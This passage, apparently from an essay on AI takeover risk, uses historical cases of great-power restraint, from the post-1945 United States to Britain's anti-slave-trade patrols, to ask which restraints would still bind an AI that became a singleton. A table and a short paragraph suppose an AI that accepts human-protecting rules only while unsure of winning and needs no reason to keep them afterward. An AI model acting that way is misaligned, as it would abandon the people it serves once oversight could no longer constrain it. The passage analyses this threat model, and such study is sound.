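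His best case is the United States after 1945, which joined its allies in NATO and in new economic institutions when it could have dictated to them. The Cold War could also explain this, because Washington needed those allies against the Soviet Union. The institutions also bound the United States only loosely. It kept a veto in the United Nations Security Council and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the council's approval. And if expected decline leads states to value institutions, the rise of China should have made the United States value them more. Instead, the United States has left the World Health Organization and threatened the territory of an ally. Leaders may not see decline coming, or may respond to it by taking what they can while they can, as Fearon's declining powers do.

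### Restraints that need outsiders

The table sorts these restraints by what each one depends on.

| Reason for restraint | What it depends on | What a singleton would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Another power may defend the weak, as in Kuwait in 1991 | An outside power strong enough to intervene | Nothing |
| A weak state is useful as a buffer or ally, as Korea was to the Ming | An outside rival | Nothing, though nobody would race to seize buffers either |
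| Other states may punish a conquest, as they punished Russia with sanctions | Outsiders who can impose losses | Nothing |
| The strong want to look lawful, as at Fashoda | An audience whose opinion matters to them | Little, unless it expects someone else to judge it |
| A leading state binds itself to rules | Expected decline, or expensive enforcement | Little |
| Conquest fails or takes too much effort, as in Ming Vietnam | Effective resistance | Little |
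| The strong state already has the land it wants | Limited wants | All of it, if the AI's wants are limited |
| The strong find conquest unthinkable | Their own values | All of it, if the AI has such values |

Expected decline could give an AI a reason for restraint before it became a singleton. While it was unsure of winning, it might accept rules that protected humans in exchange for protection if it lost. Once it had won, it would need some other reason to keep following those rules.

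The last two rows depend on what the strong party wants. Historical examples of them are also the hardest to find, because a state that spares a weak neighbour nearly always has something to fear or gain as well. The United States had already taken most of a continent before its restraint after 1945, and its pressure on Greenland shows that a satisfied power can become dissatisfied again. Wilson applied his principles to the Poles but not to the Egyptians or the Indians.

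Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade may be the best example of a dominant power acting on its values even though doing so harmed it. After banning its own trade in 1807, Britain kept warships off West Africa for about sixty years to stop other countries' slave ships. More than a thousand of its sailors died there, mostly of disease, and its sugar colonies lost market share to competitors that still imported slaves. No rival forced Britain to do this, but its government did face pressure at home from determined campaigners who organised petitions and lobbied members of parliament.
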